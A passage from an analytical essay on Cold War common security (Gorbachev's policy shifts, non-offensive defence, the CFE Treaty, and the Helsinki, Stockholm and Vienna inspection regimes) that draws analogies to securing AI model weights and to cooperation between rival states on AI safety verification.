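- Defence consumed 15–20% of Soviet GDP in the early 1980s, at least four times the American share. (Gorbachev's own figure, for some years, is 25–30%.)
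- In 1987 the Soviet Union produced 51,000 personal computers and the United States more than 8.6 million.

For comparison, Brooks and Wohlforth note that Britain's growth lagged Germany's by 0.8 percentage points a year between 1893 and 1913. That gap caused near panic among British politicians and helped reorder British foreign policy. The Soviet Union was further behind the United States, its only real rival, and was losing ground faster. Soviet officers also feared that American advances in microelectronics would produce conventional weapons that Soviet industry could not match.

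Some Soviet retrenchment began before Gorbachev and without any doctrine of mutual security. Soviet leaders ruled out direct intervention in Poland in 1980–81 because they thought it beyond their means. Brezhnev lectured his commanders in 1982 about controlling costs, and he and his two successors capped the growth of military spending. Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that the new ideas were largely a product of Soviet decline. On this account, a government that can no longer compete will find reasons to stop, and someone else would have supplied them if Palme had not.

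The dates do not settle whether economic decline or the commission's work changed Soviet policy. Marc Trachtenberg recounts in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* that, according to Wohlforth, new ideas began to reach the top leadership in 1982–83, just as the decline became undeniable. But the commission had also just finished its report, and if Bahr is right, Gorbachev had recently been hearing about it from Arbatov.

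The economic argument is strongest on why Moscow retrenched, the question Brooks and Wohlforth set out to answer. It is weaker on the form the retrenchment took. A government short of money could have bought fewer weapons but kept its tanks in East Germany, refused to admit inspectors, or held out for better terms. Critics questioned whether Soviet hardliners had a workable alternative to retrenchment, and Brooks and Wohlforth responded in a later article, *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*. If even the hardliners had no plan for continuing the competition, new ideas made less difference to the outcome.

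### Was it American pressure?

A more popular explanation in the United States credits Reagan, and above all the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his programme to develop missile defences. Supporters of this view argue that the Soviet Union gave in because it could not keep up. Holloway considers this quite misleading. Cherniaev's notes are evidence against it, though they do not fully refute it. In 1986 Gorbachev told colleagues that the Americans were counting on Soviet fear of SDI to wear the country out, and suggested that perhaps the Soviets should stop being afraid of it. In public he claimed that the Soviet Union could make the system ineffective for 10% of its cost.

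But Gorbachev did fear another round of the arms race in general, and the INF Treaty is the best evidence for the pressure argument. Reagan's negotiators had long demanded the "zero option", under which both sides would give up their intermediate-range missiles, and Moscow eventually accepted it. This looks like a success for negotiating from strength. However, Risse finds that the West German Social Democrats and their chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had already promoted the zero option in 1979.

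Bahr thought that the pressure from SDI and NATO's missile deployments had also made the Soviet generals more influential, because Gorbachev had to give them something in response. He guessed that the deployments had delayed progress by two or three years, but he called this pure speculation.

### What the idea added

Gorbachev's remarks in October 1986, as he prepared for Reykjavik, show how the explanations fit together. In Cherniaev's account, Gorbachev warned that the Soviet Union would be drawn into an arms race it could not afford and would lose, because it was exhausted. Brooks and Wohlforth quote what appear to be the same remarks, from the record of a Politburo session, as proof that decline drove the policy. In Cherniaev's longer version, Gorbachev added that Soviet proposals would fail if they weakened American security, because the Americans would never agree to them. He said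 negotiators should therefore aim for greater security for all, through equal reductions.

The first half gives a motive that does not depend on Palme's ideas. The second half applies common security to a negotiating brief, and a purely economic explanation does not predict it. A shrewd negotiator could work out the point about American consent without Palme, but Soviet negotiators mostly had not been doing so. Gorbachev complained to the Politburo that they were sluggish, stuck in old approaches, and producing nothing but deadlock.

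Without the idea of common security, Gorbachev would probably still have looked for a way out of Afghanistan and for limits on nuclear weapons, since cost and fear of war were reason enough. He would likely have bargained harder over who gave up more, and kept the tank divisions in place for longer as a bargaining chip. That would have mattered, because Western governments were slow to believe him. Holloway suggests that ideas can guide policy, help a leader win support for it, and reassure other states by giving them a context for understanding it. Soviet leaders badly needed to reassure the West. If the Soviet Union had cut its forces only because it was poor, it might have built them up again when it recovered, and Western planners would have had to allow for that.

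Common security may have had a real influence on the terms of the Soviet retreat but little on the decision to retreat. This is a guess about one country at one time.

### Why Washington was less interested

Americans heard the same ideas but did little with them. Risse attributes this to differences between the two political systems. Outsiders had very few ways to influence Soviet policy, but persuading the top leadership was enough to change it. In the United States, they can seek influence through Congress, the agencies and the press, but lasting change takes a broad coalition. Throughout the Cold War, most Americans regarded the Soviet Union as an enemy and thought of security in mainly military terms.

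A campaign for a nuclear test ban quickly got a hearing in Congress but failed to secure a moratorium. In 1986–87 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, worked with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. They wanted to prove that a complete ban could be verified, because a principal American objection was that it could not. In autumn 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a one-year moratorium, but the administration, Republicans in Congress and senior Democrats such as Senator Sam Nunn together defeated it. In early 1989, weeks after Gorbachev's UN speech, the incoming Bush administration was still describing its approach to Moscow as "status quo plus".

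In West Germany, common security took about ten years to become generally accepted, but by the mid-1980s Helmut Kohl's Christian Democrats had adopted much of it under another name. It therefore survived the change from a Social Democratic to a conservative government. West Germany's government was the first in the West to believe what Gorbachev said.

Risse's explanation is plausible, but three countries are too few to test it because they differed in so many other ways. The Soviet Union was losing the competition, and West Germany would have been the battlefield. The United States was ahead, and a state that is ahead has less reason to stop seeking superiority, so a realist could predict American indifference without considering the country's political system.

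Washington could sign the INF Treaty without accepting common security, because it got the outcome it had asked for and could see this as a reward for firmness. Rivals can apparently reach an agreement when only one of them believes in mutual security, provided that the believer is willing to make the larger sacrifice. That is a lot to expect from either side in an AI race when both think they might win.

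### How much depended on Gorbachev

Arbatov was already advising the Kremlin under Brezhnev, and the commission published its report while Brezhnev was alive. Risse finds that contacts between Western experts and Soviet institutes had almost no effect on policy until Gorbachev took over. Soviet decline alone also had modest effects in those years, capping the growth of spending but not ending the war in Afghanistan.

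Georgi Shakhnazarov, another of Gorbachev's advisers, later imagined what would have happened if the Politburo had chosen one of the old guard in March 1985. He thought the Soviet Union might have followed a "Chinese variant" of reform and survived, but that the arms race would have continued and the missile confrontation in Europe would have intensified. Holloway thinks it debatable whether anyone else could have got the job, but he agrees that the country could have taken more than one course.

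Personal contacts influenced Gorbachev at least as much as doctrine did. In the summer of 1986 François Mitterrand assured him that Reagan was "not a machine, but a human being" who wanted to end the stand-off, and Richard Nixon told him much the same. At Reykjavik he saw Reagan respond warmly to the proposal to halve strategic weapons, before the president's advisers intervened. Cherniaev says Gorbachev began to trust Reagan at that moment. In Jervis's terms, Gorbachev had come to expect cooperation from the other side. No arrangement of forces had created that expectation, and a different pair of leaders might never have developed it.

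The dependence on Gorbachev became a weakness when his authority declined. For about four years the Soviet generals complained only among themselves, but in 1989 they began to oppose him openly over the withdrawals from Eastern Europe. After he signed the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, they argued that its limits did not apply to the equipment of naval infantry and coastal defence units, because these were not ground forces. The amount of equipment was fairly small, but Western governments wondered how they could trust a delegation that reinterpreted a treaty its own leader had signed. George Bush wrote to Gorbachev that the dispute had become a central problem in relations between the two countries. After eight months of argument, the chief of the Soviet general staff flew to Washington and gave way in May 1991, months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

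## Can a state defend itself without threatening its rival?

The treaty that the Soviet generals tried to reinterpret limited tanks and artillery but not anti-tank missiles or minefields. A group of mostly West German peace researchers had been urging this approach for more than a decade. They were working on a practical problem with common security. Even a government that sincerely wants its rival to feel safe still has to equip its armed forces. They proposed non-offensive defence, meaning armed forces designed to repel an attack but poorly able to launch one.

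### Spiders, webs and missing bridges

Horst Afheldt, who did most to develop the idea, borrowed it from the theory of nuclear deterrence. Strategists considered nuclear forces stable if neither side could gain by firing first, and Afheldt wanted armies to be stable in the same way. He thought an army should pose no threat that might provoke a pre-emptive attack and offer few targets worth attacking, so he proposed scattering very small units evenly across the country.

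An invasion of Central Europe would have needed massed tanks, river-crossing equipment, supply columns, and aircraft that could strike deep behind the front. Designers of non-offensive defence wanted to cut most of these forces. They would have kept infantry with anti-tank weapons, air-defence units, artillery, mines and obstacles, and would have stored fuel and ammunition in scattered depots. Because long-range transport and armour are expensive, the designers expected the savings to pay for a stronger defence.

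Some designers thought Afheldt's version too pure to be effective and added a few tanks back. In their "spider and web" model, a stationary network of defenders (the web) covers the country, and armoured units (the spiders) move around inside it. These units are fast within the network, but they depend on it and would soon come to a halt beyond the border. Another approach keeps a fairly ordinary army but leaves out one thing that an invader needs more than a defender does, such as river-crossing equipment.

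A third design pulls tanks back from the border and leaves the front to infantry with anti-tank weapons, so any tank entering the border zone gives early warning. It has the same weakness as Palme's nuclear-free corridor, since a government that moves its tanks forward in a crisis looks as if it is about to attack.

The condition that all these designs aim for can be written in one line. Let D be a side's strength when it defends and O its strength when it attacks:

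D(A) > O(B) and D(B) > O(A)

Two rival states can both be secure if each one's defence is stronger than the other's attack. Suppose A and B each have an army with a strength of 90 when defending at home and 40 when attacking abroad. Neither can win by attacking, and neither has to worry much about small changes in the other's forces. If A then buys bridging units and bombers that raise its attacking strength to 100, B is in danger even though A is no better defended than before.

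Many of the designers distrusted parity, which the Palme Commission had wanted, because equal forces can still allow a surprise attack and a well-prepared defender can succeed with a smaller force. A common rule of thumb is that a defender needs only a third of the attacker's strength to stop a breakthrough, but the rule applies to single engagements rather than whole wars, and it can fail if the attacker achieves surprise.

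The designers had more trouble with geography and allies. A large country needs mobile forces just to cover its own territory, and those forces can also invade a small neighbour. An ally coming to help must be able to travel and attack, and so must an army retaking lost ground. One suggestion was to divide the offensive components among several states, with one supplying aircraft carriers, for example, and another the logistics, so that none could mount an offensive alone. The partners would have to trust each other a good deal.

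### What did "sufficient" mean?

Gorbachev brought a related idea, "reasonable sufficiency", into Soviet policy at the party congress of February 1986. It meant that forces need only be large enough to defend, not to match or defeat every opponent. The phrase also helped him hold down military spending, since it implied that the Soviet Union could fall behind in some categories without being in danger.

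The Warsaw Pact's leaders adopted a version of non-offensive defence in Berlin in May 1987. Ott forwarded their statement to the United Nations on East Germany's behalf in *Letter dated 29 May 1987 from the Permanent Representative* (1987). The leaders promised never to start a war or use nuclear weapons first, and to keep within "limits sufficient for defense". They wanted both alliances to cut their forces until neither could launch a surprise attack or any other offensive operation, which is close to a definition of non-offensive defence. They also proposed that whichever side was ahead in a category should make the cuts, and invited NATO to talks comparing the two alliances' doctrines before the end of 1987.

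The same statement says that an aggressor would receive a "crushing blow" and that parity is a decisive factor in preventing war. These passages could justify keeping almost all existing forces. Delivering such a blow to NATO would require much of the military capability that NATO feared, and if parity prevents war, a sufficient force is one as large as the other side's.

Soviet officers and civilians argued over this in public, which had not happened before. *Assessing the Impact of "Reasonable Sufficiency" on the Structure and Missions* (Stanley, 1992) traces the argument through their speeches and articles. One civilian analyst summed up the old thinking as "the more, the better". On nuclear forces, some writers wanted to keep parity but lower it by treaty, others thought strict parity unnecessary, and a third group wanted only a minimum deterrent. In 1988 Andrei Kokoshin, the deputy director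 of Georgi Arbatov's institute, and General Valentin Larionov set out four models of defence, ranging from one with substantial offensive capability to one with none. In practice, the forces required depended largely on the kind of counter-attack planned, because an army that only means to restore the border needs far less than one that means to carry the war into the enemy's country.

Many officers disliked this direction. In April 1989 Alexei Arbatov, a civilian analyst like his father, Georgi, published an article asking how much defence was sufficient. That August the journal *Communist of the Armed Forces* ran an article titled, roughly, "On the sufficiency of defence and the insufficiency of competence".

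In *Eastern Europe's northern tier and proposed changes in Warsaw Pact military doctrine*, Stoecker (1988) speculated that Polish, Czechoslovak and East German officers might lack enthusiasm too, partly because they worried about the defence of their homelands. They had reason to, because a strictly defensive alliance fights on its own members' soil. Afheldt's plans had the same drawback for West Germans.

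The vagueness of the phrase may have suited Gorbachev. Karasik and Nichols (1989), in *Novoe myshlenie and the Soviet military*, treat it as a tool the leadership used to divide the armed forces and keep them from acting as an interest group against changes in doctrine and spending. They found evidence that this was having some success.

Western sceptics saw little reason to believe a declared doctrine. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine* recalled that earlier Soviet leaders had given similar assurances before the invasions of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. A government can drop a declaration in a day, so changes in equipment are better evidence. Gorbachev's speech to the UN in December 1988 was therefore much stronger evidence than the 1987 statement. In TFF's *How the West can create cooperation and build peace with the Soviets* (1989),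 a group of peace researchers judged that removing 5,000 tanks, as he had promised, would considerably reduce the Soviet capacity for surprise attack, though they admitted that production of modern weapons was continuing.

### The logic in numbers

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, turned some of this into arithmetic. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1993), publishes the text. Its preamble commits the signatories to eliminating the capability for surprise attack and for large-scale offensive action in Europe. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2023) lists the ceilings, which were the same for each alliance:

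| Equipment | Ceiling for each side | Of which in active units |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no separate figure |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no separate figure |

An army needs all five of these kinds of equipment to break through a front and keep advancing. Both sides could still buy as many anti-tank missiles and dig as many ditches as they liked. Of the armoured vehicles allowed, no more than 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles or heavily armed vehicles, and no more than 1,500 could be heavily armed vehicles. The limits were stricter for vehicles more like tanks, presumably to stop either side from replacing its tanks with something almost as good.

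Article IV of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* required ground equipment outside active units to be kept in designated storage sites. A side at its limit would therefore keep 3,500 tanks in places the other side knew about, and taking them out would take time and attract attention. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the treaty also set regional ceilings and provided for on-site inspections.

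The ceilings were a compromise that set equal limits for both alliances. Each could still concentrate its 20,000 tanks for an attack, so the treaty fell well short of Afheldt's design. The treaty, which later collapsed, also contributed little to the change in Europe. The talks began in March 1989, and by the time governments signed, Germany had reunited and the Warsaw Pact had effectively collapsed as a military alliance. According to the encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty*, the treaty codified a situation that would probably have come about anyway.

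### One weapon, two uses

The main objection to non-offensive defence is that the same weapon can be used to attack or defend. An invader needs anti-tank and air-defence weapons to hold the ground it has taken, and a defender may need tanks to win it back. At Kursk in 1943, artillery and anti-tank infantry helped the Red Army stop a German armoured assault, and within weeks the same army was advancing west.

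In *Dimensions of ‘Defensive Defence’*, a critic describes advocates of defensive defence as ritually repeating two arguments, that defence is stronger than attack and that modern technology has made this advantage permanent. The second argument was weaker. Advocates hoped microelectronics would give infantry cheap missiles that made tanks a poor investment, but an attacker can buy the same electronics.

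The better-informed advocates conceded that a weapon can serve both attack and defence, but denied that this mattered, because they wanted to judge whole formations and national postures. A tank brigade with no bridging units, little transport and all its fuel in depots at home is poorly suited to conquest, even if its tanks could be used to attack. The judgement also depends on the opponent, since Vietnam's army could threaten Cambodia but hardly China. Jervis had made the ability to tell offence from defence one of the main variables in his theory of the security dilemma.

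This reply seems right for land warfare in Europe, because an offensive needs many separate things, most of them large, and an army takes years to acquire them and train with them. A rival that sees an army acquiring what it lacks has time to respond.

### What would a defensive AI posture be?

Nobody designed non-offensive defence with software in mind, so applying it to AI is an inference. A measure would count as non-offensive if it protected a country from a rival's AI, or from its own, without increasing that country's ability to harm the rival.

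Securing model weights is probably the closest equivalent to building a fortification. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Guarding them gives a laboratory no new means of attack, and it protects the rival too, since criminals who stole the model could use it against either country. The rival might still object. If it is behind and counting on theft to catch up, better security would widen the gap. If it relies on being able to sabotage a dangerous project, as under MAIM, it might see a hardened data centre as a threat to its deterrent, as some in Moscow saw Reagan's missile defences.

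Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) think rivals could develop some security standards together, even though each laboratory must keep its own arrangements secret. They suggest joint work on cryptographic protocols and on ways for outsiders, without access to a laboratory's model weights, to confirm that the laboratory is guarding them. Countries have already cooperated on cryptographic standards while keeping their own implementations private. Rivals would have to share only general information, because details could reveal weaknesses in existing systems.

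Patching software can help a state attack its rival as well as defend itself. If an engineer publishes a fix, everyone who installs it is safer, including the rival. But the engineer has to find the flaw first, and can use it to break into others' computers until they install the fix. A government that repairs its own systems without telling anyone therefore improves both its defence and its ability to attack. Patching is purely defensive only if the government discloses the flaw, and a rival cannot see which flaws a government has kept secret.

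Sharing safety research with a rival has an encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Each country was safer if the other's weapons could not go off by mistake. Bucknall and colleagues point out that early versions were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

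AI safety methods are often hard to separate from methods that make AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes models both better behaved and more capable.

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether any proposed cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They then rate the risk in four areas.

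| Area of cooperation | Advances capabilities generally | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computing and software tools) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
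| Evaluations (testing what models can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the best option because they mostly record what both sides already know. For example, rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident or what a company's safety framework should contain. The danger is political, since states sometimes use standard-setting to favour their own firms.

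Verification can be safe if the parties decide beforehand exactly what an inspector may learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, aircraft carried certified sensors with a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre could still notice more than intended, such as the type of security system. A partner could hide a backdoor in a jointly built verification tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose reducing this risk by developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

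Evaluations of AI models can reveal information that would help a rival. To learn the worst a model could do, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques they use can themselves improve the model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their systems. Tests for dangerous biological or cyber skills also require specialist knowledge that governments keep secret. Tests for false or biased content avoid most of these problems.

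These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation, leaving its benefits for later work. None of the four areas covers how to make a powerful model reliably do what people want, which is the knowledge most likely to prevent a loss of control. The example of human feedback suggests that cooperating on this research would be rated riskier than cooperating on protocols, so the safest areas for cooperation may not be the most useful.

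Capability research is the hardest of the candidates to describe as defensive. A government may be telling the truth when it says it needs stronger models to find flaws in its own networks before an enemy does. But a general-purpose model that can find flaws to fix can also find flaws to exploit, depending on what it is asked to do. An army can buy anti-tank missiles without buying bridging units, whereas buying a general-purpose model raises both D and O.

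Mutual safety might still be possible if each new model helped defenders more than attackers. That could happen if defenders got access first and used the time to fix their systems. The outcome would then depend on how quickly hospitals and power companies install updates, which researchers can't learn by studying the model alone.

A laboratory could also limit its model's ability to attack, much as an army might go without bridging units, by training the model to refuse requests for cyber-attacks or by denying it access to certain tools. This may work well against criminals who use the public version. But it does little to reassure a rival government, because the owner can restore the missing ability far faster than an army can raise and train a bridging regiment.

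The advocates' argument about whole structures might still apply to AI. An inspector could examine the entire programme rather than individual models, checking how much computing power goes to which projects, who can use the strongest systems, and whether the armed forces have connected them to their networks. But Bucknall and colleagues describe methods for verifying the use of computing hardware as still at an early stage, and warn that people can turn computing power meant for beneficial research to harmful ends. Such a change would also be harder to see than the withdrawal of Soviet tank divisions from Eastern Europe, which took more than two years and was easy to observe. A government could switch a data centre from defensive to offensive work overnight, and the building would look the same from outside.

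## How did the Helsinki and Stockholm agreements put common security into practice?

At Helsinki in 1975 and Stockholm in 1986, 35 governments agreed on ways to watch one another's armies, before any Soviet tank division had left Eastern Europe. The agreements gave each side more and earlier information about the other's exercises, but did not remove any tanks.

Neither agreement grew out of the Palme report. Helsinki came seven years before it. In 1978, France proposed the conference that later met in Stockholm, mainly out of concern about the imbalance of conventional forces in Europe, according to Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War*. Palme did give the welcoming speech when the conference opened in January 1984. The agreements still count as common security in practice, because each government gave up some secrecy so that its rivals would have less to fear.

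### How an announcement can reassure

For the first few days, an army preparing to invade looks much like an army on a big exercise, because both leave their barracks, load fuel and gather in the field. A neighbour has to guess which it is seeing, and a wrong guess either way is dangerous. In *The Crisis that Didn't Erupt*, Oleg Grinevsky, the Soviet negotiator at Stockholm, blames this kind of ignorance for the dangers of the early 1980s. In his view, neither superpower's leaders wanted war, but each side misunderstood the other and so suspected the worst.

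An announcement of a military exercise proves little by itself, because any state can make one. But if every state has promised to announce its large exercises, an unannounced concentration of troops is more likely to be an attack. As an invented example, suppose a country holds ten large exercises a year and launches an attack once every fifty years, or 0.02 times a year. With no notice rule, the chance that a given concentration of troops is an attack is 0.02/10.02, or about 0.2%. Now suppose the country announces 95% of its exercises and never announces an attack. The chance that an unannounced concentration is an attack is then 0.02/(0.5 + 0.02), or nearly 4%, about nineteen times as high as without the rule. Announced concentrations are harmless, so a neighbour can focus on the few that are unannounced.

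Requiring advance notice of military exercises relies on the weak assumption that an attacker would not give notice. A government could announce its invasion force as an exercise and gain a few weeks, so the rule also needs people who can inspect the forces. In terms of Jervis's conditions for mutual restraint, notice strengthens each side's expectation that the other will cooperate, and early warning reduces its losses if the other does not.

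### Borders for human rights

The Helsinki agreement began with a 1954 proposal by the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for a European security treaty that would confirm the status quo and leave the United States as an observer. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) lists the conditions NATO governments eventually set: full membership for the United States and Canada, a settlement over Berlin, talks on troop cuts, and human rights on the agenda. The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE) opened in 1973. Two years later the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania signed its concluding document, which was politically but not legally binding.

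In the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975), Moscow got the third of ten principles, under which the signatories regard all frontiers in Europe as inviolable. Western governments got the seventh, on human rights, which includes the individual's right "to know and act upon his rights". Each side also got a limit on the other's gain. Frontiers could still change peacefully and by agreement, which left room for German reunification. The sixth principle ruled out intervention in internal affairs, so a communist government could cite it when foreigners complained about its prisoners. The signatories gave all ten principles equal weight.

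The Helsinki signatories also recognised "the indivisibility of security in Europe", a phrase that Russia and China now use to argue against alliances. That argument is hard to reconcile with the first principle of the Helsinki Final Act, which affirms every state's right "to be or not to be a party to treaties of alliance".

The trade of borders for rights conflicts with the Palme Commission's later advice to keep arms talks separate from other disputes. There might have been no agreement without the trade, but it gave governments a reason to hold up progress on one subject because of another. In May 1986 the United States vetoed a compromise on family reunions and other human contacts at a CSCE meeting in Berne. West European governments so feared another veto at Stockholm that the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, argued against one in Washington that September. Some Americans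 worried instead that military talks would overshadow human rights. A speaker who welcomed inspection raised this concern at a hearing on the Stockholm agreement, transcribed in the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence and Security Building Measures* (2016).

The Final Act's military rules were weak. Governments would voluntarily announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead. In the Soviet Union, this applied only within 250 kilometres of its European frontier. Host governments could choose whether to invite observers. The smaller European countries had pressed for these measures, which a US government paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library called "modest but significant".

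### The Stockholm rules

At the end of 1983 the Soviet Union broke off its nuclear arms talks in protest at NATO's new missiles, and the Warsaw Pact suspended the talks on troop cuts. When the Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, it was the only East–West arms negotiation still running. A deputy director of Georgi Arbatov's institute said the Soviets would not have agreed to resume talks if the talks had been purely bilateral.

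NATO wanted concrete measures, such as notice, observers and inspection, while the Warsaw Pact wanted declarations, including a treaty on the non-use of force and a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. In the end the Warsaw Pact got 19 paragraphs reaffirming the duty not to threaten or use force, and NATO got most of its measures.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Land exercises that need notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
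| Warning | 21 days | 42 days |
| Observers | If the host chooses to invite them | Host must invite all states at 17,000 troops or more |
| Annual calendar | None | By 15 November for the following year |
| Very large exercises | No limit | Above 40,000 troops only if in the calendar, above 75,000 only if forecast a year earlier still |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from the European frontier | Everything west of the Urals |
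| On-site inspection | None | On demand, with no right of refusal |

The Helsinki rules do not require a host to give notice of an exercise with 18,000 troops, because it is too small. A neighbour that spots the troop columns on satellite photographs can ask about them through its embassy and wait for an answer.

Suppose a division holds the same exercise under the Stockholm rules, starting on 1 September 1988. The host must list it in a calendar sent to the other 34 governments by 15 November 1987. By 21 July 1988 it must send them written notice of the numbers of troops, tanks, heavy guns and helicopters, the map coordinates, and the dates of each phase. Because the exercise is above the 17,000-troop threshold, the host must also invite each government to send two observers, up to 68 people in all. Observers may bring their own binoculars if the host has examined and approved them. The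 host must give them maps, daily briefings and a chance to see the main combat units.

A government that still doubts the figures can demand an inspection. The host has 24 hours to reply and must let the inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. It may dispute the reasons for the request, but the dispute cannot delay the inspection. Up to four inspectors then spend up to 48 hours in the area, on the ground or in the air. They have no right to enter military installations or look inside vehicles. The government that sent them reports to all the other governments in the agreement. No country has to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country.

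Most of these requirements don't apply if the division is called out on a surprise alert, without its own soldiers being told in advance. The host then has to give notice only when the troops set off, and has to invite observers only if the alert lasts more than 72 hours. The exception is understandable, because armies have to practise for emergencies, but it left a large loophole in the rules.

The two sides bargained over the details. NATO wanted notice of exercises above 6,000 troops and the Warsaw Pact proposed 20,000, so they settled on 13,000, exactly halfway. NATO also wanted to cap how many inspections each country could request, which would have favoured its sixteen members over the Warsaw Pact's seven. The Warsaw Pact wanted each country to have to accept only one or two inspections a year. The final agreement capped the number each country had to accept, but at three a year. The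 two sides could not agree on whose aircraft the inspectors would use, because the Eastern governments feared spying. West German diplomats proposed that the two states involved in an inspection would choose the aircraft "by mutual agreement", which left the question open but allowed everyone to sign.

### Why Moscow let the inspectors in

The Soviet Union had long opposed inspection on its own territory, but its position softened in stages during 1986 (Los Angeles Times, 1986). On 15 January, the day he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons, Gorbachev agreed to postpone the question of naval exercises. His negotiators then accepted annual calendars of military activities and 42 days' notice of them.

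The Soviet Union accepted inspection only after an argument in the Politburo. On 26 June Gorbachev invited Grinevsky to a meeting, which was highly unusual for an ambassador. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, opposed inspection, but Gorbachev backed Grinevsky. Akhromeyev then had to go to Stockholm in late August and announce the concession himself. Hotta (2021) credits the decision to cooperation between Gorbachev, Grinevsky and Eduard Shevardnadze, the inexperienced foreign minister.

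Western pressure partly explains why Gorbachev accepted inspection, because the Americans regarded it as indispensable. But their allies were less firm. That June, British and West German officials were drafting a compromise that made concessions on inspection, and the original German version would have replaced it with stronger rights for observers. Military officers outside the Soviet Union had doubts too, and Lundin writes that the military establishments of several countries strongly resisted the idea. Gorbachev therefore accepted inspection even though several Western governments might not have insisted on it.

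Gorbachev probably accepted the inspections because he gained a lot and gave up little. Inspectors could look at soldiers in the field for two days, but the headquarters and war plans stayed closed. In return, he got an agreement when the nuclear talks had stalled, and gave the West some evidence that new thinking affected Soviet behaviour. Moscow had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. This made it easier to agree on the inspections under the INF Treaty a year later.

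### What the inspectors saw

The Stockholm rules took effect on 1 January 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers* (1987) reported that governments announced nearly 60 exercises that year, about a third of them large enough to require observers. About 30 NATO officers watched nine Warsaw Pact exercises, and about 40 Warsaw Pact officers watched eight of NATO's.

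The most important test came near Minsk. The Soviet Union had announced an exercise of 15,000 troops, enough to require notice but not observers. American intelligence spotted parts of a tank division and a motorised rifle division and suspected that more soldiers were involved. The United States demanded an inspection, and the Soviet authorities agreed almost at once. Four US Army officers flew in from Frankfurt, picked up a Soviet navigator on the way, and spent two days touring the area in Soviet jeeps and helicopters. They found no more troops than the Soviet Union had declared. The Soviet Union later made a similar inspection in Turkey.

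A West German officer at NATO said that he and his colleagues had learned little they did not already know about Warsaw Pact forces, but that this "was not really the point". They had wanted to find out whether the other side would keep to the rules. He may have understated what they learned, because the observers also noticed that Warsaw Pact units followed a fixed script, while NATO commanders in the field made their own tactical decisions. That knowledge would be useful in a war, so even this limited openness carried some risk.

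Over the following years the system became routine. Soviet inspectors came to the United Kingdom in September 1990, according to Hansard (1990). Schärli, who took part in the Stockholm negotiations, judges from the official reports that states applied the rules properly in all 18 inspections he covers, though he mentions rumours that some inspections did not reflect the spirit of the agreement. Relations between East and West were improving quickly in this period, which made the rules easier to apply, and no government that wanted to hide something had yet tested them.

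### The Vienna Documents and Ukraine

IFSH (1997), a Hamburg peace research institute, records that the CSCE states adopted new rules, the Vienna Document, in November 1990 and revised them in March 1992. Each version kept the earlier measures and added to them. The 1990 rules included visits to check military units in their normal locations, but each visit had to fit within one working day and last no more than 12 hours, as a British minister explained in Hansard's *Armament Sites*. Further versions followed, the latest in 2011.

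These rules did not stop Russia from attacking Ukraine. In February 2014, while Russian soldiers without insignia were taking over Crimea, Russia held a large surprise exercise near Ukraine's borders. Eight years later it gathered well over 100,000 troops around Ukraine and said they were there to train. The thresholds apply to a single exercise under one command, so a government can avoid them by describing one large force as several small exercises. Ukraine used the Vienna Document's procedure for asking about unusual military activity, but Russia stayed away from the meeting that followed. Days later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion. It afterwards stopped supplying the yearly data on its forces.

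More notice or more inspectors would have done little to help, because Western governments had already watched the build-up by satellite for months and publicly warned of an invasion. Confidence-building measures help a state show that it has no plan to attack. They can also make an attack harder to disguise, and Russia's refusal to explain its build-up did give some warning. But the Vienna Document left it to each government to act on that warning. Of the two games Jervis describes, these measures suit the Stag Hunt, in which each state prefers to cooperate if the other does, and Russia did not have that preference in 2022.

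### Could governments give notice of AI work?

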